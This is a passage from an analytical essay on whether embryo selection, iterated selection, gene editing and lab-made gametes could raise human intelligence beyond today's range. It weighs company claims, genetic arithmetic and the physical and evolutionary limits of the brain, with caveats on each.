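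The company's researchers then tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings whose data they had not used to build it. The score's correlation with test results, adjusted for age and sex, was about 0.41 among people in general and 0.36 within families. Correcting for measurement error raised the within-family correlation to about 0.45, according to the abstract of the researchers' 2026 paper, quoted in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

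The correction matters because the UK Biobank test has only 13 questions. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at about 0.61, so much of the variation is noise that no genetic prediction could capture. The standard method divides the observed correlation by the square root of the test's reliability. For the sibling result, that gives 0.355 ÷ √0.607, or 0.46, and combining it with a smaller sample of American children brings the estimate to 0.45. The method is reasonable for embryos, since parents presumably care about a child's ability rather than the result of one short test, but it assumes that the noise is unrelated to genes.

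The formula gives 7.3 points for the best of ten embryos and 5.5 for the best of five using the company's corrected figure, or 5.8 and 4.4 using the uncorrected one. Either pair of gains would be much larger than the 3 points and 2.5 points that Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019.

Outsiders have only partly checked these claims. The paper was peer reviewed, but the company withheld the full method for building its score because it sells the product. One of the three reviewers recommended rejection unless the company disclosed the method. Other researchers with access to the data can repeat the statistical comparisons using their own scores, but they can't rebuild the company's score to confirm its accuracy. The company says that a score made from public data shows the same general pattern. The Marginal Revolution post offers only an opinion that results like these will hold up.

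There are two reasons for caution about the size of the effect. First, when Herasight's researchers compared siblings, the correlation fell by about an eighth, so the explained variance fell by nearly a quarter, whereas Lin and colleagues found a loss of about half. The results may be compatible, because the company left data on educational attainment out of its score, and those data are especially prone to reflect family background. Second, the uncorrected sibling result corresponds to about 12.6% of the variance, close to the 14% given in the sceptical essay as the maximum for common variants. Either the company's score already captures nearly everything such variants can predict on tests of this kind, or the estimated maximum is too low.

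Other companies have focused on disease. Carmi Lab describes Genomic Prediction as offering risk scores for a panel of diseases, and *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes a similar service from Orchid for conditions such as schizophrenia and cancer. Evidence that these services reduce disease risk wouldn't show that selection for IQ works, or vice versa, because a small underlying change can move someone just below the threshold for a disease and so count as a large reduction in risk.

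No company can yet point to an adult it selected as an embryo for intelligence. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* dates the first birth after selection on several polygenic scores to the middle of 2020, so that child is about six. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review of embryo testing, calls polygenic screening experimental and notes that most of the data come from models. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, the screening isn't part of standard care, and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready for clinics.

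### From embryos to births

The *n* in the formula should count only embryos that can become children, and many can't. Karavani and colleagues give five as the median number of viable embryos from an IVF cycle. In their preprint, they also report that 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the woman is 35, and 60% when she is 40. Some of the remaining embryos are lost to freezing, failed implantation or miscarriage. Repeating the cycle produces more embryos, but each attempt costs money and carries some medical risk, and the woman is older each time.

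Failed transfers can greatly reduce the gain. Suppose a couple has five embryos, each with a 50% chance of leading to a birth, and the clinic transfers them one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The top embryo becomes the child half the time, the next one a quarter of the time, and so on. Among couples who have a child, the average advantage falls from 1.16 standard deviations to 0.66. With *r* = 0.3, the gain falls from 3.7 points to 2.1, and with Herasight's 0.45, it falls from 5.5 to 3.1.

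*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients and the best score available in 2016. Choosing among ten embryos with that score would have gained about 3 points if all ten could have produced a child, but with the losses included, the gains were 0.39 and 0.68 points. Better scores would raise both figures in proportion, but couples with only one viable embryo would still gain nothing.

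### Ancestry

Most people in the large genetic studies have European ancestry, and scores built from these studies predict less well in other groups. A variant in a score often has no effect itself but tends to be inherited with a nearby variant that has one. Which variants are inherited together differs between populations, so a variant that predicts well in Britain may predict poorly elsewhere.

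Herasight reports that its score kept 66% of its effect among African Americans, according to Marginal Revolution. If the same loss applied between siblings, the 7.3-point gain from choosing among ten embryos would fall to 4.8. The company's estimate for East Asian Americans was lower, at 59%, but it came from only 136 people and is very uncertain. Carmi Lab notes that accuracy also varies with age, sex and social class. These losses reflect the data scientists have collected, and larger studies in other populations should reduce them.

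### Side effects on other traits

Many variants affect several traits, so choosing for one trait can change others. A genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how far the genetic effects on two traits go together. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports that IQ has a genetic correlation of 0.21 with autism, 0.06 with anorexia, −0.25 with conscientiousness, and −0.10 with both extraversion and agreeableness. Selecting for intelligence alone might therefore produce children who are, on average, slightly less conscientious and slightly more likely to be autistic.

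The essay gives a larger effect for selection on educational attainment, which some companies might use as a substitute for IQ. It estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos this way could multiply the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4, for example from 1 child in 100 to 1.4 in 100. Parents could reasonably object to that, though most of the children would be unaffected.

Other overlaps are favourable. Karavani and colleagues note that IQ is negatively correlated with most psychiatric disorders. Herasight's 2026 paper found no evidence of substantial harm, and within families a higher score was associated with a lower risk of heart and metabolic disease. However, its search for psychological side effects was limited because it compared children from different families, and the children were Americans aged nine and ten, mostly too young to have developed anorexia or bipolar disorder.

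A clinic could avoid some side effects by selecting on several traits at once, but the gain in each would be smaller. If it gave equal weight to *k* uncorrelated traits that it could predict equally well, the gain in each would be 1/√*k* of the gain from selecting on that trait alone. With four traits, a 5-point gain in IQ would shrink to 2.5 points. Couples who mainly want a healthy child would probably give intelligence even less weight.

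### What one round does for the argument

Embryo selection provides fairly good support for premise 1, that biological means can raise the ability of healthy, well-fed children. The best evidence, found by several research groups, is that genetic scores still predict differences between siblings. Siblings share the same parents and home, and chance largely determines which variants each one inherits, so a correlation within families is close to an experimental result. The main uncertainty is the size of these correlations. A typical couple with five embryos might expect a gain of 2 or 3 IQ points after losses.

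One round of embryo selection gives almost no support to premise 2, that gains can accumulate until people are more able than anyone who has lived. With a perfect genetic score and 1,000 embryos, average parents could expect a child with an IQ of about 124, and roughly 1 person in 19 already scores that high. Very gifted parents would start higher, but they too would be limited to the variants they already carry.

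Shulman and Bostrom reached a similar judgement in 2014, expecting embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years. They thought larger changes could build up over several generations, or much sooner if laboratories could turn the cells of selected embryos into eggs and sperm, use these to make new embryos, and select again.

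## Repeated selection and gene editing beyond today's human range

A single round of embryo selection can only pick among combinations of one couple's genetic variants. A second round could combine the best embryos of several couples, and a third could combine the best of those. Ten rounds would take ordinary families about 250 years, because each generation takes some 25 years to grow up and have children. Iterated embryo selection would fit all ten into a few years by keeping every generation except the last in the laboratory.

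### Iterated embryo selection

Shulman and Bostrom divide the procedure into four steps, in a passage that *Choose the best of your virtual children* reproduces. The laboratory reads the DNA of a batch of embryos and picks those with the highest scores. It turns stem cells from the chosen embryos, which can develop into any tissue, into eggs and sperm. It then fertilises eggs from one embryo with sperm from another to make new embryos, and repeats the process until large genetic changes have built up. Only embryos from the last round go into a womb. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the eggs and sperm would mature within six months, so ten rounds would take about five years.

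The idea is older than their paper. A participant in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, a forum thread about the philosopher Robert Sparrow's proposal for "in vitro eugenics", traces the idea to a 1998 paper by the geneticists Haley and Visscher on using genetic markers in breeding. According to the encyclopedia entry *iterated embryo selection*, Shulman first described the present version in 2009.

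Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing one embryo in ten would add less than 65 IQ points over five rounds and less than 130 over ten. These ceilings assume a perfect genetic score and are slightly higher than five or ten times the single-round gain of 11.5 points. They expected diminishing returns to keep real gains below these ceilings. They put the limit for additive variants between 100 and 300 points.

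Returns diminish because selection reduces the genetic differences between embryos. Once every embryo carries the favourable version of a variant, the laboratory can't use that variant to choose between them. The table assumes each round removes 15% of the remaining genetic variance, which is an invented figure. The last column uses the within-family correlation of 0.45 that Herasight claims for its score, and assumes the score works equally well in every round.

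| Rounds of choosing 1 in 10 | Shulman and Bostrom | Perfect score, 15% loss per round | Herasight's score, 15% loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 7.3 |
| 5 | under 65 | 49 | 31 |
| 10 | under 130 | 82 | 52 |

Premise 2 requires people more able than anyone who has lived. Roughly 100 billion people have lived, so on an exact bell curve the highest IQ among them would be about 200, or 100 points above today's average. Starting from average donors, neither of the last two columns reaches that level. Donors with IQs of 145 would help, but if narrow-sense heritability is 0.5, they would pass on only half of their 45-point advantage, and the first embryos would average about 122. Ten rounds of selection would then take the line to about 204 with a perfect polygenic score and 174 with Herasight's.

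A few thousand living people would have an IQ of 174 or more if the bell curve held that far out. In a population that averaged 174, some people, though not all, would be smarter than anyone before them. Even if its members were genetically almost identical, upbringing and chance would leave a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, which would put one person in a hundred above 199. On paper, then, a real score and good donors come close to what Bostrom needs, provided that IQ points still measure differences in intelligence at that level.

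If a laboratory started with one couple and kept crossing brother and sister embryos, only about a third of the couple's original variation would remain within the line after five crosses. Embryos would also inherit two copies of harmful recessive variants, which do little damage in a single copy. Shulman and Bostrom therefore wanted either many donors or some selection against those variants. But donors from many parts of the world would make the score less accurate, since today's scores work best in people of European ancestry.

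Using more donors also makes each one less closely related to the child. If sixteen donors contribute equally, each is about as closely related to the child as a great-great-grandparent. A couple could restore a closer relationship by crossing the finished line with their own eggs or sperm, but a child with one ordinary parent would inherit only half the line's average advantage. A separate line for each couple may be too expensive anyway. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gave a rough guess of $1 million to $100 million for a set of optimised embryos.

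### Hsu's argument from unused variation

In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu asks how far above average a person's intelligence would be if they had the favourable version of every genetic variant that affects it. To answer this, he has to assume that very many variants matter and that their effects mostly add up.

Suppose there are 10,000 such variants, all with the same effect, and that each has a favourable version with a frequency of 50%. Everyone has two copies of each, making 20,000 copies in all, and the average person has 10,000 favourable ones. Since each copy is like the toss of a coin, the standard deviation is

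√(20,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √5,000 ≈ 70.7 copies.

The best possible genome has 20,000 favourable copies, 10,000 more than average. One genetic standard deviation is 70.7 copies, so this genome is about 141 standard deviations above average. For *N* variants of this kind, the best possible genome is √(2*N*) standard deviations above average.

Hsu gives about 100 standard deviations because he uses the simpler approximation √*N*, which leaves out the frequencies. Both figures are enormous because the favourable and unfavourable copies almost cancel in every living person. Someone six genetic standard deviations above the mean, roughly where Hsu places von Neumann, would have only 424 more favourable copies than average, which raises the favourable share from 50% to about 52%. The chance that ordinary reproduction would produce the best genome is about 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰⁰, so we can't infer whether such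 a genome is possible from the fact that nobody has ever had one.

The result depends on how common the favourable versions are. Hsu expects most to be common already, because natural selection probably favoured intelligence for a long time and kept harmful variants rare. If the unfavourable version of each variant has a frequency of 10%, the average person carries 2,000 unfavourable copies, with a standard deviation of 42.4. Removing them all would produce a gain of 47 standard deviations, a third of the first figure. In Hsu's own illustration, the average person has 1,000 unfavourable variants, and removing them all would produce a gain of only about 32 standard deviations.

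The number 10,000 is a rough estimate. Hsu compared the DNA of pairs of people from a sample of several thousand and estimated how many more differences a pair had for each standard deviation by which they differed in ability. He got about 40, compared with about 261,000 differences between any two people, and the statistical noise was larger than the signal. He took the result mainly as evidence that the number of variants is not much above 10,000. The room for improvement depends on the square root of this number, so a quarter as many variants would still leave half as much room.

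### Why the calculation doesn't predict a mind

Hsu's argument is good evidence that nobody has come close to exhausting the genetic variation people already carry. It is much weaker evidence of what the best genome would produce, because the effects being added together were estimated from people with ordinary mixtures of variants.

Applying the same arithmetic to height shows the problem. Hsu found about the same number of variants per standard deviation for height as for intelligence. If height has a heritability of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, 141 genetic standard deviations would add nearly nine metres. The genetic variation is real, but human bones could not support a person more than ten metres tall, so something other than a shortage of variants would stop the growth.

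People have still converted the calculation into an IQ. In *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, a commenter who attributed an estimate of IQ 900 to Hsu revised the figure to 550 and then to 400. Another participant objected to all such figures for several reasons, including that additive genetic effects have a standard deviation of about 10 IQ points rather than 15. Hsu's stated opinion is more restrained. He thinks some possible genomes are as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond a normal person, which would put them about twelve standard deviations above the mean. In the equal-frequency model, reaching that level takes about 54% of the favourable copies.

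### Selection in maize and poultry

Breeders have pushed some traits far outside their original range. Hsu quotes the population geneticist James Crow on a maize experiment that began near the end of the nineteenth century and has run for more than 100 generations, with one strain selected for high oil content and another for low. The two strains now differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation, and the high-oil strain was still improving when Crow wrote. Hsu also notes that wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day, a rate that probably no wild chicken ever reached.

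These results show that selection can go beyond the existing range. A gain of 100 IQ points is 6.7 standard deviations, much less than the maize breeders achieved, even allowing that the 32 standard deviations are the gap between two strains that moved in opposite directions. Dairy breeders also use additive genetic scores, and their progress should continue for many generations, according to a review of predictions for Holstein bulls that Hsu quotes.

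Iterated selection could initially work faster than maize breeding did. If the two maize strains moved equally, each shifted by about 0.16 standard deviations per generation, whereas selection with a perfect score would initially shift IQ by about 0.77 per round. Selecting that hard from a small number of embryos uses up variation sooner. Maize could also acquire useful new mutations over a hundred generations, but few would be likely to arise in ten laboratory rounds.

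A more serious difference is that maize breeders can measure the oil in each new crop. If a variant stops helping or starts doing harm, they can see this and change what they select. A laboratory can't measure an embryo's intelligence, so it would have to make ten rounds of choices using effects estimated in ordinary people, and would learn whether those choices were right only when the children grew up. A cautious programme could stop after two or three rounds, raise some children and then update its score, but it would lose most of the speed that makes the method attractive.

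A further objection in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* is that intelligence may have less room for improvement than egg-laying did. Laying an egg every day was of no use to wild chickens, so evolution had left that trait far below what selection could achieve. Intelligence was probably useful to our ancestors, so evolution may already have made the easiest improvements. The commenter still expects some gains, for example because people today have plenty of food and could support a brain that uses more energy. Selection can also reach a physical limit while genetic variation remains. A hen's body needs about a day to make an egg, so her laying rate has almost stopped rising.

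### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Genetic effects that look additive in living people might not add up in an edited genome. Suppose two variants each slow the same chemical process in the brain, and correcting either one makes the process fast enough. A study of living people would find a benefit from each correction, because few people carry both variants. Correcting both in the same genome would give that benefit only once. Hsu explains that effects look additive when the variants are rare, even if the biology is full of interactions. An additive model that fits living people well therefore can't rule out interactions that would matter in a very different genome.

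A departure from additivity that is small at first can become large. As an invented example, let *x* be the number of standard deviations that the additive model predicts, and let the real gain be *x* − *x*²/100. At two standard deviations the shortfall is 0.04, or less than half an IQ point, which would be very hard to detect. The gain peaks at 25 when *x* is 50 and falls to zero when *x* is 100, so Hsu's upper limit would be far too high. But the 100 points that premise 2 requires correspond to only about 9.4 genetic standard deviations, where the shortfall is less than a tenth of the predicted gain. The real curve could bend sooner. The example shows only that a reason to doubt an IQ of 1,000 isn't necessarily a reason to doubt an IQ of 200.

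Side effects also grow with the size of the IQ gain. The sceptical essay on embryo selection gave a genetic correlation of 0.21 between IQ and autism, which hardly matters for a gain of a few points. If that correlation held over a gain of 9.4 genetic standard deviations, the genetic liability to autism would rise by about two genetic standard deviations. If the heritability of this liability is 0.8, the rate of autism would go from 1 child in 100 to more than 1 in 4. A laboratory could select against autism at the same time and accept a smaller gain in IQ, but it could not select against a side effect that nobody had thought to measure.

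Participants in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* discuss a rare mutation whose carriers apparently scored about 25 IQ points higher than expected and began to go blind in their twenties. The evidence comes from a single family and may be a fluke, but the blindness would explain why a variant that helps intelligence so much hadn't spread.

Repeated selection could plausibly raise ability well above what is usual, and perhaps to the top of the human range, because there is enough genetic variation and breeders have made comparable changes in other traits. It is still unknown whether the final gains would produce minds better than any before or only people with an unprecedented score, and no study of ordinary genomes can settle this.

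### Editing many variants at once

Gene editing changes a variant directly instead of waiting for a favourable combination to appear. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a short piece of genetic material to guide an enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA. *Designing babies* (2025) explains that a change made in an embryo would in theory reach the cells of every organ, including the brain. Editing could also introduce rare variants that neither parent has.

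In *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025), Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues modelled the effects of editing several disease-related variants in the same embryo. They calculated that changing up to ten variants could cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%, and found large reductions for heart disease, Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and depression. They cited predictions that such editing will become feasible within three decades.

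The diabetes result is large partly because disease risk depends on a threshold. In the standard model, everyone has a position on a bell curve of liability, and those beyond the threshold fall ill. If 10% fall ill, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. For only 0.2% to fall ill, it must be 2.88 above. The ten edits therefore have to shift liability by 1.6 standard deviations, or 0.16 each, which moves nearly everyone who would have fallen ill back below the threshold.

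Intelligence has no such line, and its known common variants are weaker. The largest one in an early study has an effect of about 0.03 standard deviations per copy, or half an IQ point, according to *embryo editing*, a set of notes on the subject. Even that was comparable to the total gain the notes' author expected from one round of embryo selection in 2016, after losses. But ten edits of this size, each changing both copies, would add at most 10 points. In the model with 10,000 equal variants, each copy adds only 0.15 points, so a gain of 100 points would require changing about 670 copies.

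The chance of a mistake grows with the number of edits. If each edit has a 99% chance of succeeding without damage, ten edits have a 90% chance of all succeeding, and 670 have a chance of about 0.1%. If each edit is 99.9% reliable, the chance for 670 rises to 51%. Laboratories could improve these odds by editing stem cells, growing them, checking their DNA and continuing only with cells that have no errors. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a survey of possible techniques, lists both repeated editing like this and repeated selection. Either method would depend on turning the finished cells into eggs or sperm.

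Gene editing also requires more knowledge than embryo selection does. Many variants in a polygenic score are only markers for nearby variants that affect the trait. Editing a marker would have no effect, and in most cases nobody yet knows which nearby variant is responsible.

The editing paper drew several replies. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), published in the same issue of *Nature*, accepts that the modelling makes large reductions in risk theoretically possible, but argues that the technology carries considerable danger and uncertain benefits. This is a strong objection to treating embryos now, but a weaker one to a forecast for thirty years ahead, though that forecast depends on editing becoming safer and better informed. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* objects that scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit heritable editing.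 A commentary carried by Medical Brief predicts that precise editing on a large scale will take some decades and urges societies to use the time to prepare.

Advocates want to do much more than reduce disease. *How to Make Superbabies* imagines children intelligent enough to do Nobel-worthy research. Visscher and colleagues' results don't establish that this is possible, because they depend on a small number of variants with fairly large effects on disease.

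Writing a whole genome from scratch would avoid the need to make hundreds of separate changes. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the cost at about $1 billion in 2016 and described the approach as unlikely to be feasible for decades. Whole-genome synthesis would also make the doubts about additive effects more pressing, because a laboratory could create a genome far outside the human range without any intermediate generations.

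### Laboratory-made eggs and sperm

Iterated selection can't begin until laboratories can make working human eggs and sperm from stem cells. According to Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026), the biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi and his colleagues turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs in 2016. The eggs produced healthy pups, which had normal lifespans and healthy young of their own. Conception adds that the process has been far easier in mice than in larger animals.

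Conception, a start-up in Berkeley, California, announced in June 2026 that it had made early human egg cells. Its researchers turned blood cells into stem cells, and grew these into both egg precursors and the cells that support them in an ovary. Together the cells formed thousands of "mini-ovaries". Some of the precursors entered meiosis, the cell division in which matching chromosomes exchange DNA and an egg ends up with one set of chromosomes instead of two.

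No one had publicly claimed to get this far with human stem cells, but the cells are primary oocytes, which have not finished meiosis or grown to full size, so they can't yet become embryos. The evidence also comes from the company's own account. Raj (2026), in *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells*, reports that Conception's chief executive, Matt Krisiloff, said the company still had a lot of work to do before clinical trials. When a woman asked whether to put off freezing more of her eggs, he said freezing was probably still a good idea.

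A team at Oregon Health & Science University took another route, described in Observador's *Cientistas avançam no tratamento da infertilidade criando óvulos artificiais* (2025). The researchers replaced the nucleus of human eggs with the nucleus of a skin cell. A skin cell has 46 chromosomes and an egg should have 23, so they induced the new cell to discard half of its chromosomes before adding sperm. About ten embryos survived for several days, all with numerous abnormalities, and the researchers did not implant any. Paula Amato, a member of the team, expected at least ten more years of work before the method could help infertile patients. The method also uses up a donated egg for every egg it makes, so it would be a poor source of the large numbers of eggs that iterated selection needs.

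Making human sperm in the laboratory presents similar problems. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) reports on researchers who examined claims that laboratories had done this, and on the scientific and safety problems that remain.

Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that determine which genes the embryo will use, and some genes work only if they come from the mother or only if they come from the father. Growing cells in a dish can disturb these marks, and the damage doesn't show in the DNA sequence. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* treats getting the marks right as a central difficulty for both selection and editing. Iterated selection would be especially vulnerable, because the laboratory would have to erase and restore the marks in every round and would not see whether it had succeeded until a child was born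 at the end.

The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm was 2033, according to *iterated embryo selection*. Such a birth would remove one obstacle, but a laboratory running ten rounds of selection would need the process to work ten times in succession, for both eggs and sperm, without accumulating damage, while a clinic helping an infertile couple needs it to work only once.

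### Edited embryos and the law

A few gene-edited children have already been born. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. He had targeted a single gene, so the case offers little evidence about changing hundreds of variants that each have a tiny effect.

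Two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced in 2025 that they would work on embryo editing. Both said they aimed to prevent inherited disease. That is an easier target than intelligence, because some severe diseases result from a single faulty gene and researchers often know which change would correct it.

Many countries, including Britain and Canada, forbid heritable gene editing, according to *Designing babies*. In the United States, Congress has used spending laws since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Iterated selection wouldn't necessarily count as editing, since it doesn't deliberately change DNA sequences, but some laws would still prohibit it. British clinics, for example, may implant only embryos made from eggs and sperm that came from a person's ovaries or testes, which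 rules out embryos from every generation after the first.

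## Physical and evolutionary limits on a better brain

Even an ideal genome would have to build a brain out of living cells. Neurons use a lot of energy, give off heat, send signals slowly and have to fit inside a skull, so intelligence might stop rising long before the supply of favourable variants ran out. Evolution is another reason for doubt, because natural selection should already have produced a much better brain if one were possible with only minor drawbacks.

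### What neurons can and can't do

The physical limits bear on different forms of superintelligence:

| Limit | Approximate value in humans | Form it mainly restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | At most 200 times a second | Speed |
| Signal speed | At most 120 metres a second | Speed, and quality in much larger brains |
| Energy | 10 to 20 watts | Speed and quality |
| Heat | Leaves in blood that arrives at body temperature | Speed |
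| Wiring | 35% of brain volume | Quality |
| Skull size | 1.4 litres of brain | Quality |

None of them limits the number of brains, so a collective superintelligence could avoid most of them by adding people.

In a book passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom writes that a neuron firing 200 times a second is about ten million times slower than a modern microprocessor. Anything the brain does in under a second can therefore involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing a huge number of things at once, which works well for recognising a face but helps little with a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before.

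Most neurons fire far more slowly than 200 times a second, because the brain doesn't have the energy for faster firing. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) estimates that an average of just over three firings a second per neuron would use up the brain's normal energy supply. At 200 a second, a 20-watt brain would need about 1,300 watts, roughly as much as a hairdryer.

All that energy would become heat. Between 750 and 1,000 millilitres of blood flow through the brain each minute, enough to carry away 20 watts if the blood leaves 0.3 to 0.4 °C warmer than it arrived. At 1,300 watts and the same flow, the blood would leave at least 20 °C warmer, which is hot enough to cook the brain. Heat is less of a problem for a larger brain than for a faster one. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design of the cerebral cortex* (2014) concludes that heat isn't the main limit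 on brain size, provided that blood flow increases along with energy use. The largest mammalian brains weigh about 5 kilograms, according to *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size* (2009), so a warm-blooded body can cool a brain more than three times as heavy as ours, at least in whales.

The brain is efficient compared with computers, but it uses far more energy than the physical minimum. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) compares its 10 to 20 watts with about 400,000 for a supercomputer running a detailed simulation of brain tissue. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Moving a nerve impulse from one gap in a nerve fibre's insulation to the next takes more than a million times as much,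 about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, according to an estimate quoted in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. Far more efficient thinking machines are therefore physically possible, but genetic selection would still be working with ordinary neurons.

Signal speed limits how large a brain can be. Bostrom calculates that a brain can be no larger than about 0.11 cubic metres if a signal has to travel between any two points in it and back within 10 milliseconds. A signal moving at 120 metres a second covers 60 centimetres in half that time, and a sphere 60 centimetres across has a volume of 113 litres. That is about the volume of 80 human brains, but only the thickest axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from neurons, are that fast. Most axons in the brain are thinner and slower.

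Thicker axons would take up too much room. According to *The human and mammalian cerebrum scale by computational power and information resistance* (2013), the speed of signals in an axon rises in proportion to its diameter, but the space it takes up rises with the square of the diameter, and a thick axon seems to carry no more information than a thin one. If a brain doubled in length, width and height, its axons would have to be twice as thick to keep delays the same, and only a quarter as many would fit into a bundle of a given cross-section.

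Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, estimates that processing capacity peaks at a brain size of about 3,500 cm³, two to three times the size of ours, and expects any further growth to make a brain less efficient. As primate brains get larger, grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies and local connections, grows roughly in proportion to the whole. White matter, the long-distance wiring, grows faster. It makes up 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35% in humans, and would make up about half in a primate with a 3,000 cm³ brain. Evolution may also have made some of the easier efficiency gains already, since *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* explains the separation of the two tissues as a way to shorten signal delays.

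Hofman concludes, contrary to Bostrom, that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. But Hofman's own figures leave considerable room for brains to grow. Human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains, so growing by another two and a half times would be a change on nearly the same scale, even if the returns diminished near the peak.

His estimate also assumes that a larger brain would follow the existing primate plan. *Biology, geometry and information* points out that birds have smaller, lighter brains than mammals, with a different structure, yet achieve comparable intelligence. Size also explains little of the difference in intelligence between people. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, give the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability as about 0.33, so size accounts for about 11% of the variance. A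 limit on brain size would not affect the other sources of variation.

Working memory may be one of them. Bostrom notes that people can hold only four or five chunks of information in mind, and suggests that a mind with more room might immediately see relationships that we have to work out slowly. None of the physical limits explains why the number is five rather than ten.

### Why evolution might have stopped here

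The evolutionary objection is that if a larger working memory or a sharper mind were useful without major drawbacks, people would already have one. Biologists have improved the memory of mice by making them produce more of a single receptor in the brain. If such a small change is enough, there is probably a reason wild mice don't have it. Psychologists who make this objection say that cognitive abilities involve trade-offs, so more of one is not always better.

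A trade-off can arise within a single task. Suppose someone stays with one approach to a problem for *t* minutes before switching to another, each switch wastes *T* minutes, and *F*(*t*) is the total payoff from staying for *t* minutes. The average payoff per minute is *F*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*). It is highest when

*F*′(*t*) = *F*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*),

which is the point at which staying a moment longer would bring in no more than the average. As an invented example, let *F*(*t*) be 1 − e^(−*t*/2) and let *T* be 4. A person who gives up after one minute then earns 0.079 a minute, and one who gives up after three minutes earns 0.111, which is about the best possible. A drug that tripled persistence would turn the first person into the second. But it would make the second person persist for nine minutes, and the payoff would fall to 0.076.

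Results with stimulants fit this pattern. Modafinil, which keeps people awake, has improved test performance in people with lower IQs but not in those with higher ones. Amphetamines have helped weak performers on a word-association task and made strong performers worse. These drugs are therefore least likely to help people who already perform well, the group an enhancement programme would most need to improve.

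Improving one ability can also damage another. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied Shereshevskii, a man whose memory seemed to have no limit but who had trouble recognising faces. He remembered every change of expression so exactly that the same face looked different each time. His case shows how forgetting details could be useful, though a single case can't show that an excellent memory always causes this problem.

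The size of the change matters too, because a small departure from an optimum can do much less harm than a large one. Suppose a brain divides a fixed amount of tissue between two abilities, and each ability equals the square root of its share. An even split gives the highest total. A 60–40 split raises the first ability by 10% and lowers the second by 11%, so the total falls by only 0.5%. A 90–10 split raises the first by 34% and lowers the second by 55%, so the total falls by 11%. If intelligence works like this, the objection is weak against premise 1, which needs only modest gains, and much stronger against premise 2, which needs people unlike any who have lived.

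### When the objection fails

Bostrom and Sandberg base a test on the objection. For any proposed enhancement, they ask why humans haven't already evolved it. If nobody has a good answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer.

An enhancement that evolution didn't produce could still be useful if conditions have changed. Our ancestors were often short of food, for example, and most people in rich countries are not. It could also be useful if people want something that evolution didn't favour, such as reliable contraception, or if evolution was unable to produce the trait. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the argument, uses the appendix as an example of this last case. Having no appendix might be an advantage, and a surgeon can remove the whole organ at once. Evolution would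 have to shrink it gradually, and a smaller appendix is more likely to become inflamed.

The test works well on an enhancement the chapter considers, a treatment that makes the brain grow slightly more before birth or for slightly longer in infancy. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and in a newborn it uses about 60%. When food was scarce, a larger brain would have put mother and child at risk. It would also have made birth more dangerous, because the baby's head has to pass through a pelvis narrow enough for walking upright. Delaying the growth until after birth would have made childhood longer and riskier.

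These drawbacks are now much smaller. A 20% larger brain would raise an adult's total energy use by about 4%, or 80 kilocalories a day for someone who eats 2,000, which is about a slice of bread. Caesarean sections make large heads less dangerous at birth. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore give the idea a "green light". Their reasoning seems right, though it explains only why evolution might not have produced a change that would benefit people today.

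It doesn't show that the treatment would work, or how well. If brain volume has a standard deviation of about 10% of the average, and if the correlation of 0.33 is entirely due to size affecting ability, a 20% larger brain would add about 10 IQ points. Extrapolating to Hofman's peak gives about 75 points, less than the 100 that premise 2 requires. The real gain would probably be smaller because a larger brain has longer delays, which better food and obstetrics don't reduce.

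Stimulants do worse on the test. Sleep saves energy, which matters less now, but it also has other functions that scientists don't fully understand. A drug that lets people sleep less might interfere with those functions, so Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution.

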